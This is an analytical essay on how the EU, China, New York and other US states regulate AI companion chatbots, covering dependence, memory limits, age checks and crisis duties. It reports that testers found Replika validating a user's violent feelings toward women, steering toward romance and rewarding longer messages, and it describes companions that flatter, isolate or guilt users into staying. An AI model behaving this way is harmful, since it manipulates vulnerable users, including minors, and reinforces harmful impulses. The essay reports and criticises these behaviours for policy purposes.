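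Replika was more cautious at first. It rejected explicit violence and recommended caution when Mark described fantasies of kidnapping or hurting people as pranks. Over several weeks it became more involved and eventually contributed suggestions. When Mark said in a romantic conversation that he sometimes wanted to beat women, it validated his feelings. It also moved towards romance while still set to "friend", and rewarded longer messages with more points. Its suicide safeguards still worked, and it gave him helplines when he confirmed suicidal thoughts.

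My AI refused romantic and sexual conversation with Anna and referred her to adults and support services, although it sometimes ended conversations abruptly when she was distressed. The testers could not establish that it was safer than the other products, because they tested each one with a different user who had different problems. They did not test My AI with Mark or Replika with Anna, and Anna had told My AI that she was a minor.

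SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC claim that the design of companions violates the ban on manipulation, but their tests cannot support such a broad claim. Invented users cannot lose sleep or friends, so the testers could observe the techniques but not the significant harm that Article 5 requires. The change in Replika's behaviour is more useful evidence, because someone who sent each violent message from a new account would have missed it. A few weeks of conversation may reveal some risks that single prompts miss. However, the conversations had no script, so a second team might get different results.

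The Digital Services Act also offers less than the European Commission's list suggests. Its heaviest duties, including assessing risks to users' well-being, apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC cite 2025 figures of about 20 million monthly users worldwide for Character.AI and 40 million total users for Replika. By those figures, neither could reach the threshold. Snapchat exceeds it, with 94.7 million monthly users in the EU, and its chatbot was the most guarded of the three.

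### Classifying companions by what they do

Medical device law also has a gap, which is the main subject of Gennari and Palmieri's article. When it is unclear whether a product is medical, the EU's Court of Justice gives decisive weight to the manufacturer's stated purpose. So a company that sells a chatbot for "well-being" can avoid the clinical requirements it would face if it sold much the same conversation as a treatment for depression. Gennari and Palmieri add that the general product-safety rules are an uncertain fallback, because the drafters did not have purely digital conversation services in mind.

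Gennari and Palmieri want authorities to look at function as well as stated purpose. They propose five signs that a companion needs scrutiny as a health product:

- It gives tailored guidance or reassurance to people in distress.
- It holds conversations that resemble counselling.
- It adapts to the individual user over time.
- Users will foreseeably rely on it in place of professional care, or alongside it.
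- It reaches vulnerable people, such as minors.

This would make it harder to escape the law through careful marketing, but it would also cover many systems. A general assistant that remembers its users and answers questions about panic attacks shows most of these signs, even if people mainly use it to write emails. The proposal is not meant to turn every companion into a medical device, but it requires only "a combination" of signs, without fixing how many, so a developer could not be sure in advance whether it needed clinical evidence.

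Their other, weaker suggestion is to treat companions as general-purpose AI models, the large models on which many products run, and have the Commission declare them a systemic risk. The Act defines models separately from the systems built on them, and Replika is a system. The extra duties would fall on the supplier of the underlying model, which may be a different company with no control over how the companion flirts or what it remembers. They also try to stretch Article 5 to cover companions as models, which is unnecessary because the article already covers AI systems.

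### Low risk, a missing category or too little evidence

The lack of a category for companions explains their light treatment better than low risk does, since the Commission never found that they were low-risk. Under Article 7, the Commission can add a use to Annex III only if it belongs to one of the eight existing areas. Even if a large, careful trial showed that companions caused serious depression in one user in a hundred, the Commission could not list companionship as such. It would have to ask Parliament and the member states to change the law.

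The lack of evidence helps explain why the Commission has not asked, but the classification also contributes to that lack. Providers of high-risk systems must monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents to the authorities. Providers of text companions have no such duty under these rules, so the Commission is waiting for evidence that it has not required them to collect.

European legislators can act without years of experience when they consider a harm clear enough. The same review identified a possible gap concerning AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. In July 2026 the Omnibus added bans on both, effective 2 December 2026, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Enforcers had no more experience applying Article 5 to these systems than to companions, but they could recognise the banned output. An inspector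 can ask a system for such an image and see whether it produces one, whereas no single message from a companion would show that a user has become dependent on it.

Under the AI Act, the difficulty of measuring companions has so far helped them, because a use must pose a demonstrable risk before it can be added to Annex III's list of high-risk uses. The testing explanation predicts the opposite, that regulators will be stricter with products they cannot measure. The Act also does not fit the explanation that regulators object to companions on principle. Article 5 bans some practices largely because of values, such as certain kinds of social scoring, but it does not ban artificial friendship. Legislators could still add a ninth area to Annex III to cover companions, and the proposed EU KIDS Act would directly regulate the relationship between companion and user.

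## Rules aimed at the relationship itself: the EU KIDS Act proposal and China's measures

Negreiro and Anaç (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, noted in May that the EU had no legal framework specifically for AI companions and that very few countries had proposed one. Since then, China's measures on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026, and the European Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act on 17 September. Both regulate how a product forms a relationship with its user. The AI Act addresses this only through its bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerability. The Chinese measures protect adults as well as minors, while the European proposal protects only minors and still needs the agreement of Parliament and the member states.

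### What Article 14 would require

The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* mostly concerns social media. It would stop children under 15 from opening accounts on their own on certain social networks and video platforms. It would set no such age limit for AI companions, although the European Parliament (2025), in a non-binding resolution on minors online, had called for a minimum age of 16 for both companions and social media, with access from 13 if parents consent. Galissaire (2026) explains in *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* that under the Commission's version even a ten-year-old could use a companion if a parent enabled and controlled the access.

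Article 14 applies to two categories, AI companions and general conversational chatbots. The definitions can cover both apps sold as friends and all-purpose assistants, according to Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* He finds the boundary between the categories hard to predict but of little legal importance, because the duties are the same. A company would therefore gain nothing by renaming its artificial girlfriend an assistant. If minors can use the product, the provider must:

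- avoid design features and system behaviours that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies";
- by default, not reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations, except where safety requires it;
- assess the risks before release and keep monitoring them afterwards.

Other rules cover chatbots built into social networks, video platforms and games. The provider may not switch the chatbot on automatically, display it prominently or encourage minors to use it, and must make opting out easy.

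These duties apply to every user unless the provider has established that they are over 18 (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*). Providers can establish this through age assurance, which includes exact checks and estimates based on a user's behaviour or card details. An adult whose age the provider cannot establish would get the children's version, with its restricted memory.

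Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said that chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. Her description goes further than Article 14, which, as Roeingh notes, does not ban emotional engagement. A companion could still comfort a child whose dog has died. The Commission could have written a much simpler text if it had only wanted to keep machines out of children's friendships.

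Accounts of the proposal differ on which companies it would cover. LaCasse, in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*, reports that only very large platforms would have duties, which would exclude Replika and Character.AI based on their 2025 user numbers. But Roeingh describes an exemption from post-release monitoring for micro and small enterprises, which would be unnecessary if the law covered only very large platforms. Article 14 therefore probably applies to smaller companion services too. LaCasse reports a maximum fine of 6% of worldwide annual revenue.

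The exemption could cover companions with hundreds of thousands of users, since the EU usually defines a small enterprise as one with fewer than 50 staff, and a company of that size can run such a service. The company would have to assess the risks before release, when it has the least evidence, but could stop assessing them after release, when more evidence becomes available.

### The evidence behind the proposal

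Four months after deciding only to monitor AI companions, the Commission proposed binding duties. It could do so without finding the missing evidence, because a new law does not have to meet the AI Act's test for adding a high-risk use.

The Commission published the proposal with a staff working document on its impacts. Roeingh cites the document for the point that a companion's harm may become apparent only across many innocuous interactions, which is a reason to regulate design but not evidence of how often harm occurs. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act*, the proposal also draws on a report from the chairs of an expert panel, consultations with children, parents and teachers, and a 2026 research project on children's experiences online. Consultations can establish what children do and what worries their parents, but finding out whether a particular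 feature makes children dependent requires comparing children who have it with children who don't.

A separate French survey has the same limitation. YouGov questioned 970 people aged 11 to 17 in June 2026 for interface, a European think tank. Of the 11- and 12-year-olds, 16% regularly used AI companions, although most such services set a minimum age of 13. Among companion users, 59% felt they spent more time on the services than they would like, compared with 45% of general-purpose AI users. Half of regular companion users had negative emotions at least weekly, compared with 38% of all respondents. Galissaire warns against reading the difference in time spent as evidence of addiction. She also warns against concluding that companions cause the negative emotions, since unhappy teenagers may be more likely to seek out a companion.

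The survey is more relevant to parental controls. Among the 11- and 12-year-olds, 40% reported using general-purpose AI at least weekly, but parents' estimates came to only 26%. Parents who don't know that their child talks to a chatbot will not set limits on it. Article 14 would address part of this problem by denying access to children under 13 until a parent enabled it, but that works only if the provider can tell that a child is under 13.

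### The memory rule and a child in danger

Suppose a 14-year-old tells her AI companion on Monday that she has thought about killing herself, and on Tuesday asks it to help her write a letter thanking her best friend for everything. If the companion cannot use Monday's conversation, the request looks ordinary, and the companion will probably just write the letter. With access to that conversation, it should consider that the letter may be a goodbye, ask her how she is and direct her to people who can help.

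Article 14(1)(b) restricts reuse because, according to recital 32, a lasting memory lets a system accumulate sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns. The safety exception would let Monday's disclosure carry over, but it is harder to say how much else may carry over with it. A dated note that she mentioned suicide would be enough to change the response on Tuesday, so the companion would not need to remember the song that made her cry. If she had also said that her father hits her, the companion would need to remember that too, because otherwise it might advise her to talk to her parents.

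A companion can also use the same fact either to check that a girl is safe ("Last night you told me you had thought about suicide. Are you safe now?") or to seem more like someone who loves her ("I've been worrying about you all day"). An inspector could probably tell these uses apart in a transcript, though a provider might argue that a girl who feels cared for is more likely to accept help.

A slower decline would be harder to handle. Suppose she never mentions suicide but talks about one fewer friend each month. To respond, the companion would have to compare conversations over half a year, and it is unclear whether a provider could call this necessary for safety. If not, the memory rule would make it harder to notice the dependence that the rest of Article 14 is meant to prevent. The provider could still study usage records to improve the design, since the rule restricts what the system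 uses in later conversations.

Whether or not the Commission intended it, the rule would make tests of companions more representative. Without a lasting memory, the companion a tester tries on a new account would be much closer to the one a child has been using for months, although the child would still have changed. However, a companion that keeps one conversation open indefinitely might never reach a "later" one, and the Commission would need to close that loophole for the rule to have much effect.

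### Where attachment becomes dependence

The main objection to Article 14 is that nobody can say where attachment becomes dependence, so a provider would have to predict at release which users' attachments will become harmful. A companion is useful to a lonely teenager because it comforts her, and if it does that well, she will want to come back. Roeingh adds that the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. A company can also create a friend-like product without intending to, because language models can become agreeable and empathetic through ordinary training. Article 14 does not expressly address this.

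One response is to regulate conduct that can be recognised without diagnosing anyone. Roeingh's examples of the grey area include a bot that acts upset when the child leaves, presents itself as irreplaceable or pulls her away from other people. All of these are visible in a transcript. The proposal already takes this approach to social media, where Article 9 names autoplay, endless feeds and rewards for posting among the designs that encourage compulsive use. A similar list for companions would miss designs invented later, but it would give small companies rules they could follow.

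Another reply is that "likely to create" refers to a product's general effect rather than its effect on one child. A company could randomly give some users a version that says it missed them and others a version that doesn't, then compare how many in each group come back compulsively or stop seeing friends. The comparison would be informative even if researchers disagreed about exactly when an individual becomes dependent. Trials of this kind have had mixed results. Few ethics committees would let a company try to make children dependent, so such trials would also be hard to run on the people the law is meant to protect.

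Legislators can also choose an arbitrary line, as they do with speed limits. A time limit is easy to check but is a poor measure of dependence. A girl who opens a companion for two minutes whenever she feels anxious may be more dependent on it than a boy who talks to one for three hours during a long train journey.

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen answered that the KIDS Act reverses the burden of proof, so that platforms must show they are safe by design. This places the burden of uncertainty on platforms, but a company cannot prove that it has stayed within a limit nobody has defined. A cautious provider might make its chatbot cold towards distressed children, which would reduce dependence but might also stop them from confiding in anyone. The conduct rules seem to me the most workable part, and China has already enacted several.

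### How China's draft became law

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published a draft of the measures for comment on 27 December 2025. It and four other government departments issued the final version on 10 April 2026. The measures are still titled "interim", but they have been binding on providers since July.

China's final measures are narrower than the draft. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025) would have covered any public service that simulated human personality, thinking and communication and interacted emotionally with people. Read literally, that might include an airline chatbot that apologises for lost luggage. The final measures cover only services with *continuing* emotional interaction, such as care, companionship and support. According to a full translation, City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*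 (2026), Article 2 excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research.

The exclusion applies only if the service does not involve continuing emotional interaction, so a homework tutor that becomes a student's confidant could lose it. Excluded tools are still regulated. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) notes that China's general rules on generative AI cover any such technology offered to the public. But companions must also meet further duties because of the relationship they offer. The EU AI Act does not make this kind of distinction.

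Providers must carry out a safety assessment when they launch a companion, add companion features or change the technology significantly, and must send the report to the provincial internet regulator. They must do so again when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check that a companion has completed its assessment before listing it.

The second assessment is a sensible addition because real usage data exist by then. The report must cover how long people use the service, how old they are, and how the provider handles crises, and a company can't know much about any of these at launch. The assessment still cannot rule out rare harm. If 100,000 people used the service for a year and no suicide was linked to it, the rule of three would only show that the rate was probably below 3 per 100,000 users a year.

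### Reminders, dependence and leaving the conversation

Chinese providers must tell users they are dealing with AI. After every two hours of continuous use, they must also remind the user to watch the time. In City-Yuwa's translation of Article 18, this reminder is a separate duty that covers everyone, although Latham & Watkins list it among the steps for users who show signs of dependence. If each break restarts the clock, a user could spend five and a half hours a day in three sessions of an hour and fifty minutes without getting a reminder.

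Article 18 also requires the provider to remind a user who tends towards excessive dependence or addiction, by a pop-up or something equally prominent, that AI generated what she is reading. Article 10 requires the provider to be able to warn of dependence, and forbids it from making the replacement of social contact a goal of the service. The measures set no threshold for dependence. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, commented on the draft that quantified thresholds were hard to set in such a high-level document, and it expected national standards to supply the detail.

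These users may be harder to find than the measures imply. In the chats Nguyen and colleagues studied, the two signs that language models missed were compulsive returning and no longer needing other people. But unlike those researchers, a provider can see every login, so it could count returns directly instead of having a model infer them from the text.

The rule on leaving is much easier to enforce. When a user asks to stop, by pressing a button, speaking or typing a keyword, the provider must end the service promptly and may not keep the user talking. If a companion keeps asking a 15-year-old for ten more minutes every night, an authority applying the EU AI Act would have to prove significant harm. A Chinese inspector would only need to type "goodnight" and check whether the service ends.

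### Crises and the dropped human takeover

China's draft measures would have required a person to take over the conversation when a user clearly stated an intention to commit suicide or self-harm, but the final measures do not. If a user shows extreme emotional swings, Article 13 requires the companion to generate calming messages and encourage her to seek help. If her life is clearly in danger, or she is suffering a major financial loss, the provider must step in to help and promptly contact her guardian or emergency contact.

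Human takeover would have been expensive for a service with millions of users, and a badly trained operator might do worse than a well-designed script. But without an operator, software alone may decide whether a crisis is real before the service calls a user's family. If a service with a million users wrongly identified a crisis for one in a thousand of them each year, it would needlessly alarm 1,000 families. A correct alert can also be dangerous, for example if a woman gave her violent husband's number when she registered.

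Including financial loss makes more sense in light of fraud. An older man who tells his AI companion that he is about to send his savings to someone he met online is not suicidal, but a call to his daughter might keep him from losing the money.

### Older users and imitated relatives

The draft also barred providers from imitating the relatives of older users, but the final measures do not include that ban. Under Article 15, providers should guide older people in healthy use, display risks prominently and respond promptly when they need help. The measures themselves would therefore allow a company to offer a widow a companion that talks like her absent son, as long as it did not manipulate her or make her dependent. Personal data rules may restrict the use of his voice or messages, and *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), a law-firm analysis, mentions a separate draft on digital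 virtual humans.

Article 6 even encourages companies to expand childcare services and companionship for older people. The government is therefore unlikely to object in principle to machines as companions, since it promotes them to the people most likely to accept one as a substitute for visitors.

Providers may not offer minors virtual partners or virtual relatives, and they need a parent's consent to offer any other human-like service to a child under 14. They must also provide a minor mode with time limits and let parents block particular characters. Evidence of safety would not lift the ban on virtual partners, so of all the rules in the measures, it looks most like an objection of principle, although officials may have judged the risk too high to allow exceptions.

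A ban on roles also leaves out a good deal, because a character called a study partner can still tell a lonely boy that nobody else understands him. Tech Policy Press' *Intimate functionality a phrase defining the next year of AI regulation* argues from a 2025 survey of British teenagers that the AI confidant matters more than the AI lover. Of the 1,279 teenagers screened, 1,009 had used an AI companion. The article adds that general-purpose assistants share the features that produce dependence, including flattery and interactions that prolong use.

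The legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the measures for sorting vulnerable people by too simple a criterion and want mental state to count as well. That would protect a depressed man of 40, whom an age rule misses. But the provider would have to find out who is depressed, and would then hold the information that someone wishing to exploit him would want.

### What triggers the duties, and for whom

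| | EU KIDS Act proposal | China's measures |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Companion or general chatbot that minors can use | Human-like service with continuing emotional interaction |
| Homework assistant | Included if it meets the chatbot definition | Excluded unless it offers such interaction |
| Adults | Protected only until the provider establishes their age | Protected |
| Older people | No separate rules | Guidance, risk warnings and help |
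| Virtual partner for a minor | Allowed unless the design is likely to create dependence | Banned |
| Earlier conversations | Not reused for minors by default, except for safety | Users can copy or delete them |

The EU proposal and China's measures treat general question-answering systems differently. China's measures don't cover these systems until the interaction becomes emotional, even though they are open-ended and hard to test. If regulators were mainly concerned about difficulty of testing, we would expect the measures to cover them. The EU proposal fits that explanation better because it includes general chatbots and requires a risk assessment before release. But it would also make sense to someone who thought children confide in assistants as readily as in companions.

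The penalties differ even more. China's maximum fine is 200,000 yuan (about US$30,000), even when a violation has harmed someone's life or health. A fine that size would have little effect on a large company, but the measures also allow orders to suspend the service and removal from app stores, which would have a greater effect.

### What adults in the EU might gain

The KIDS Act would not protect European adults whose age the provider has established. They are more likely to get protection from the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law that the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026. In September, Galissaire expected it to address many of the design practices that the KIDS Act targets, and consumer law can protect adults as well as minors.

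Before the proposal appeared, *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* (Goutbeek, 2026) argued that it should address the incentives behind the designs. OpenAI decided in January 2026 to introduce advertising in ChatGPT, which more than 100 million Europeans use, many of them for emotional support or relationship advice. Goutbeek thinks advertising will give AI companies the same motives that degraded social media, with risks that users and regulators will find much harder to detect. Companies that sell companion subscriptions have a similar motive, since users who no longer need the product stop paying.

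Any benefit for adults depends on the final law that Parliament and the member states adopt. A ban on hidden charges would help a lonely man of 40 cancel his companion subscription, but it would do nothing about messages pleading with him to stay unless the law also treats emotional pressure as an unfair commercial practice.

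## New York and other US states: exempting chatbots that stay on one topic

New York's S9051B, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, bars companies from building certain features, including emotional appeals, into chatbots for minors. Adults can have them once the company has checked their age. The law also makes open-endedness part of a legal test, because a customer-service bot is exempt only if it can't answer questions about anything except the company's business. China's measures exclude the same bot unless it offers continuing emotional interaction.

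### Which chatbots and which features

The law regulates "covered AI companions", a term that covers much more than companions. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), the text as passed, defines it as any generative AI system that people use in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". The definition applies even if the company does not design or advertise the system as a friend.

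New York's earlier companion law, in force since 5 November 2025, is much narrower, though it protects adults too. According to Arnall Golden Gregory's *Nationwide Wave Ahead?*, it applies to systems that simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. Operators must look for signs of suicidal thoughts, direct users to crisis services and remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to AI.

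S9051B adds a list of features that companies may not offer to minors. A chatbot has such a feature if at any point in a conversation it does one of the following:

- suggests that it is human, alive or has human emotions;
- implies a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over her;
- offers personal opinions or makes emotional appeals;
- flatters the user;
- raises her emotions unprompted, beyond a direct response to what she wrote;
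- uses health or personal information that she gave more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session;
- deceives minors about being a machine;
- promotes suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse;
- encourages secrecy, isolation or avoiding professional help;
- puts engagement ahead of its own safety guardrails;
- produces sexually explicit material.

The twelfth category lets the attorney general add other features that simulate companionship or deceive minors. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports an observation by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, that unprompted emotional questions helped define a companion in 2025 and now count as unsafe for minors. The same is largely true of memory, so a company can hardly offer minors a product that fits the older definition.

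A company may offer the listed features only to users whose age it has checked, so adults get the children's version until then. It can accept a user's word that she is a child, but not that she is an adult. It must offer more than one method of checking, including one that either avoids government identification or keeps the user anonymous. In most cases it must delete the information immediately afterwards.

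The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, the return of profits and the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data. The law does not specify whether each offending reply is a separate violation. If it is, a chatbot that sends minors a million replies a day and flatters them in one of every 10,000 would produce 100 violations a day, with daily penalties of up to $2.5 million.

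The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 under the bill text, but Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) mentions a news report that gives 1 June instead. According to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing*, New York's governor can change a law's wording later through "chapter amendments".

### Five chatbots under New York's law

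The restrictions do not apply to a chatbot that a company provides solely for one of these purposes:

- customer service or information about a business's products, if the chatbot "is unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose";
- efficiency improvements, research or technical assistance, on the same condition;
- a business's internal purposes or employee productivity, with no limit on topics.

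An airline's customer service chatbot is exempt if it can discuss only flights, baggage and related topics. If it will also help a passenger with her English essay, the airline loses the exemption. Losing the exemption doesn't itself break the law, but the airline must then keep the listed features away from minors and anyone whose age it hasn't checked. For example, if one of these passengers wrote on Monday that she uses a wheelchair, the chatbot could not use that information when she asked about boarding on Wednesday.

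A strict topic limit could also do harm. If a stranded teenager tells an airline's chatbot that he wants to die, giving him a helpline number arguably falls outside the bot's purpose. The attorney general is unlikely to sue over that, but a nervous company might still program the bot to reply only that it handles flights.

The law has no exemption for games, so it covers a fantasy game character whose lines are generated by a language model, even if the character can talk only about dragons. If the character tells a 12-year-old that it has missed her, it suggests that it has human emotions. If a human scriptwriter had written the same line, the character would fall outside the law, which covers only generative AI.

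Education has no exemption either. The maker of a chatbot that only helps with algebra homework might argue that tutoring counts as research or technical assistance, but no court has considered this. If the argument fails, the chatbot can still teach children, as long as it doesn't flatter them or use the other listed features.

A general assistant can't meet a topic limit, so its provider must check users' ages or switch off the listed features for everyone it hasn't checked. Bot Mutiny found no court decision or regulation on whether the law covers general assistants, but the definition makes it hard to argue that it doesn't.

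A companion app faces the same choice but has more to lose, because the listed features are much of what it sells. Without them, a child could still tell the app about a quarrel with her sister, but the app could not bring up the quarrel the next day or claim to care how it ended.

### What the topic limit measures

Legislators added the topic limit while the bill was moving through the Senate. The first version, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026), exempted customer-service bots even if they could discuss other topics. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--A* (2026) exempted them only if they could not leave their subject and gave only direct responses. The final version dropped the direct-response condition and added the exemption for research and technical assistance.

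Without the one-topic limit, a company could put a friendly, talkative character on a shopping site and call it customer service to qualify for the exemption. Inspectors can also check the limit fairly easily. They can ask an airline's bot about a breakup and see whether it answers, although a few hundred refusals would not prove that it never will.

A chatbot that stays on one topic can still cause harm, yet the exemption removes all twelve restrictions, including the one on promoting self-harm and disordered eating. A diet-pill seller's chatbot limited to discussing the seller's products could encourage a 15-year-old to starve herself without breaking S9051B, although the seller might break other laws.

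Of the laws discussed so far, New York's fits the testing explanation best. It covers general assistants as well as companions, and a company can avoid it by narrowing its product. In the same session, legislators passed a five-year moratorium on AI toys while a task force studies their effects on children's development.

The list of features fits that explanation less well, because a company cannot get an exemption by proving that a feature is harmless. If a large trial found that a chatbot's mild flattery did children no harm, the chatbot would still be illegal for minors. This resembles an objection in principle to children having machines as friends. The objection does not extend to adults, who can have an artificial friend after an age check. The state itself buys companion robots for older people.

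### California, Washington, Oregon and Connecticut

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, defines a companion chatbot partly by whether it can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many interactions. The law exempts bots used only for customer service or several other business purposes. According to Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026), definitions like this may cover tutors and assistants even if companionship is not their main function.

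Washington's HB 2225 comes closest to naming open-endedness as the problem. It exempts narrow educational tools that follow a school curriculum, but only if they "do not provide open-ended conversational companionship". It also bans several kinds of emotional manipulation of minors, including a chatbot expressing loneliness when a child tries to leave.

Oregon's SB 1546 is narrower. A system counts as a companion only if its maker designed it to simulate a relationship through much the same three behaviours listed in New York's 2025 law. Software that operates solely for education is exempt, even if it converses well. The Oregon and Washington laws both take effect in January 2027.

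| Chatbot | New York S9051B | California SB 243 | Washington HB 2225 | Oregon SB 1546 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline help bot | Exempt if it can't leave its subject | Exempt if used only for customer service | Exempt unless it forms an emotional relationship | Exempt if solely for customer service |
| AI game character that can discuss only the game | Covered | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Algebra tutor for schools | Probably covered | Covered if it can sustain a relationship and meet social needs | Exempt if not an open-ended companion | Exempt |
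| General assistant | Covered on a plain reading | Possibly covered | Possibly covered | Covered only if designed to simulate a relationship |
| Companion app | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The exemptions for games in California, Washington and Oregon also apply only if the character sticks to the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. New York's drafters extended this existing topic limit to customer-service bots.

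Connecticut's law prohibits offering minors a companion chatbot if its provider could reasonably foresee that it was capable of certain harmful interactions (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*). These include encouraging self-harm, violence or disordered eating (PPC Land, *Connecticut's AI bill targets companion bots, hiring tools and frontier models*) and offering mental health services, with tightly defined exceptions. The law counts almost any AI model that simulates human conversation as a companion.

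Nearly any open-ended chatbot will produce something on such a list if enough users try, so a company may struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the behaviour. A bot that can only give train times easily passes the test. In 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill with a very similar test because it could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on companions for minors, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025).

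By September 2026, twelve states had AI companion laws. Those in New York, California and Hawaii were in force, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington were due to take effect in 2027. New York's S9051B did not add to the total because the state already had a companion law.

Tobey and colleagues found that all twelve states require providers to disclose that users are talking to AI and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. All except Hawaii exempt some business or other narrow uses. At the time, only New York and Rhode Island lacked stricter rules for minors, and S9051B adds them in New York. Many states also restrict chatbots that claim to offer therapy.

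### What legislators knew

Washington's legislature gave its reasons in the bill. It accepted that companion chatbots may provide emotional support (Washington State Legislature, *An Act Relating to regulation of artificial intelligence companion chatbots*). It thought minors were at greater risk because long, personalised conversations could blur the line between human and machine, "potentially leading to emotional dependency" or reinforcing thoughts of suicide (Washington State Legislature, *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225*, 2026). These findings describe how chatbots might cause harm but don't estimate how often they do.

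Parents whose children had died or harmed themselves after using chatbots also testified before state legislatures and the US Senate. In New York, Assemblymember Alex Bores, one of the bill's sponsors, cited the death of Adam Raine, and the Assembly passed the bill unanimously, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. In Washington, an advocate cited the suicide of a 23-year-old ChatGPT user to argue that the ban on manipulation should also protect adults (The Nexus of Privacy's *HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments*), but the law's ban still covers only minors.

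Surveys showed that many young people were using these products. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that campaigns on children and technology, found that 72% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month. It also helped draft New York's bill, along with the attorney general's office. Yanes (2026) reports in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* that a RAND study found 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had asked chatbots for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed. The study came out in June 2026, probably too late to influence the legislature, which finished its session in the first week of that month.

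There was also some evidence that companions helped people. In a Stanford study, 3% of young adults who used a companion credited it with temporarily halting their suicidal thoughts. Such reports cannot establish what would have happened without the companion, but neither can the individual deaths cited as evidence of harm.

The cases gave legislators good reason to worry about severe harm, and the surveys showed that millions of children might be exposed to it. Legislators could not learn from either which of New York's twelve features were dangerous or whether a chatbot confined to one topic was safer. Those who want to prevent deaths need not wait for that evidence, but New York's list of features rests largely on judgment about what a chatbot should not do to a child.

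### Objections to New York's law

The Business Council, which represents New York employers, opposed the bill in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*. It argued that the bill would cover reading aids, coding assistants and tutors that pose none of the dangers of companions. It said poorer students who can't afford private tutoring would suffer most. It also thought the legislature should wait to see how the 2025 law worked.

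Some of its criticisms no longer apply because they concern an early draft, which would have banned chatbots from calling themselves "I" and let injured users sue for punitive damages. Legislators removed both provisions but made the rule on flattery stricter. The first version barred a chatbot only from putting flattery ahead of the user's safety, while the final one bars all flattery.

The breadth is easier to defend if the tools can work without the listed features. A tutor can explain fractions without claiming to be a child's friend. The topic limit accounts for the chance that a child who opens a chatbot for homework will end up telling it about her parents' divorce. But it is often unclear what a tutor may say. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of a chatbot that tells a child "I'm proud of you for telling me that", which might be encouragement or illegal flattery. Gluck,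 an analyst at the forum, asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (quoted in Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

California's newer law, SB 1119, which Newsom signed in September 2026, is more lenient toward companies that make an honest mistake. It generally requires reasonable measures against harmful behaviour, along with risk assessments and independent audits. A company can show an auditor what it did to prevent flattery, whereas New York's law offers no such defence.

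The memory rule causes the most worrying problem. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that if a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar that contains peanuts, the law may bar the chatbot from using what she said to warn her. The chatbot could still tell every child that the bar contains peanuts, but a general warning like that doesn't work for a girl who mentions suicide on Monday and asks for help with a farewell letter on Tuesday. S9051B has no safety exception for such cases, unlike the EU KIDS Act proposal. A company might argue that the 2025 law's duty to detect suicidal thoughts allows it to use Monday's conversation, and the attorney general could settle this with clear guidance.

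Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, thinks the law's vague wording raises concerns under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. Supporters can reply that the state is regulating the design of a product for children. That reply is stronger for a chatbot that feigns loneliness than for one that offers an opinion about a poem. The topic limit might also be open to challenge, because US courts are usually more suspicious of rules that depend on what someone is talking about. If a court struck down one provision, the severability clause would keep the rest in force.

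The Business Council also objects that companies will have to collect sensitive data from adults to check their ages. The deletion rule and the option of an anonymous check reduce this risk, though a company could still mishandle the data. A company that wants to avoid checks can give everyone the restricted version. California's SB 243 applies its rules for minors only when the operator knows that a user is a minor, which protects adults' privacy but gives operators a reason not to find out users' ages.

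### Bills in Congress

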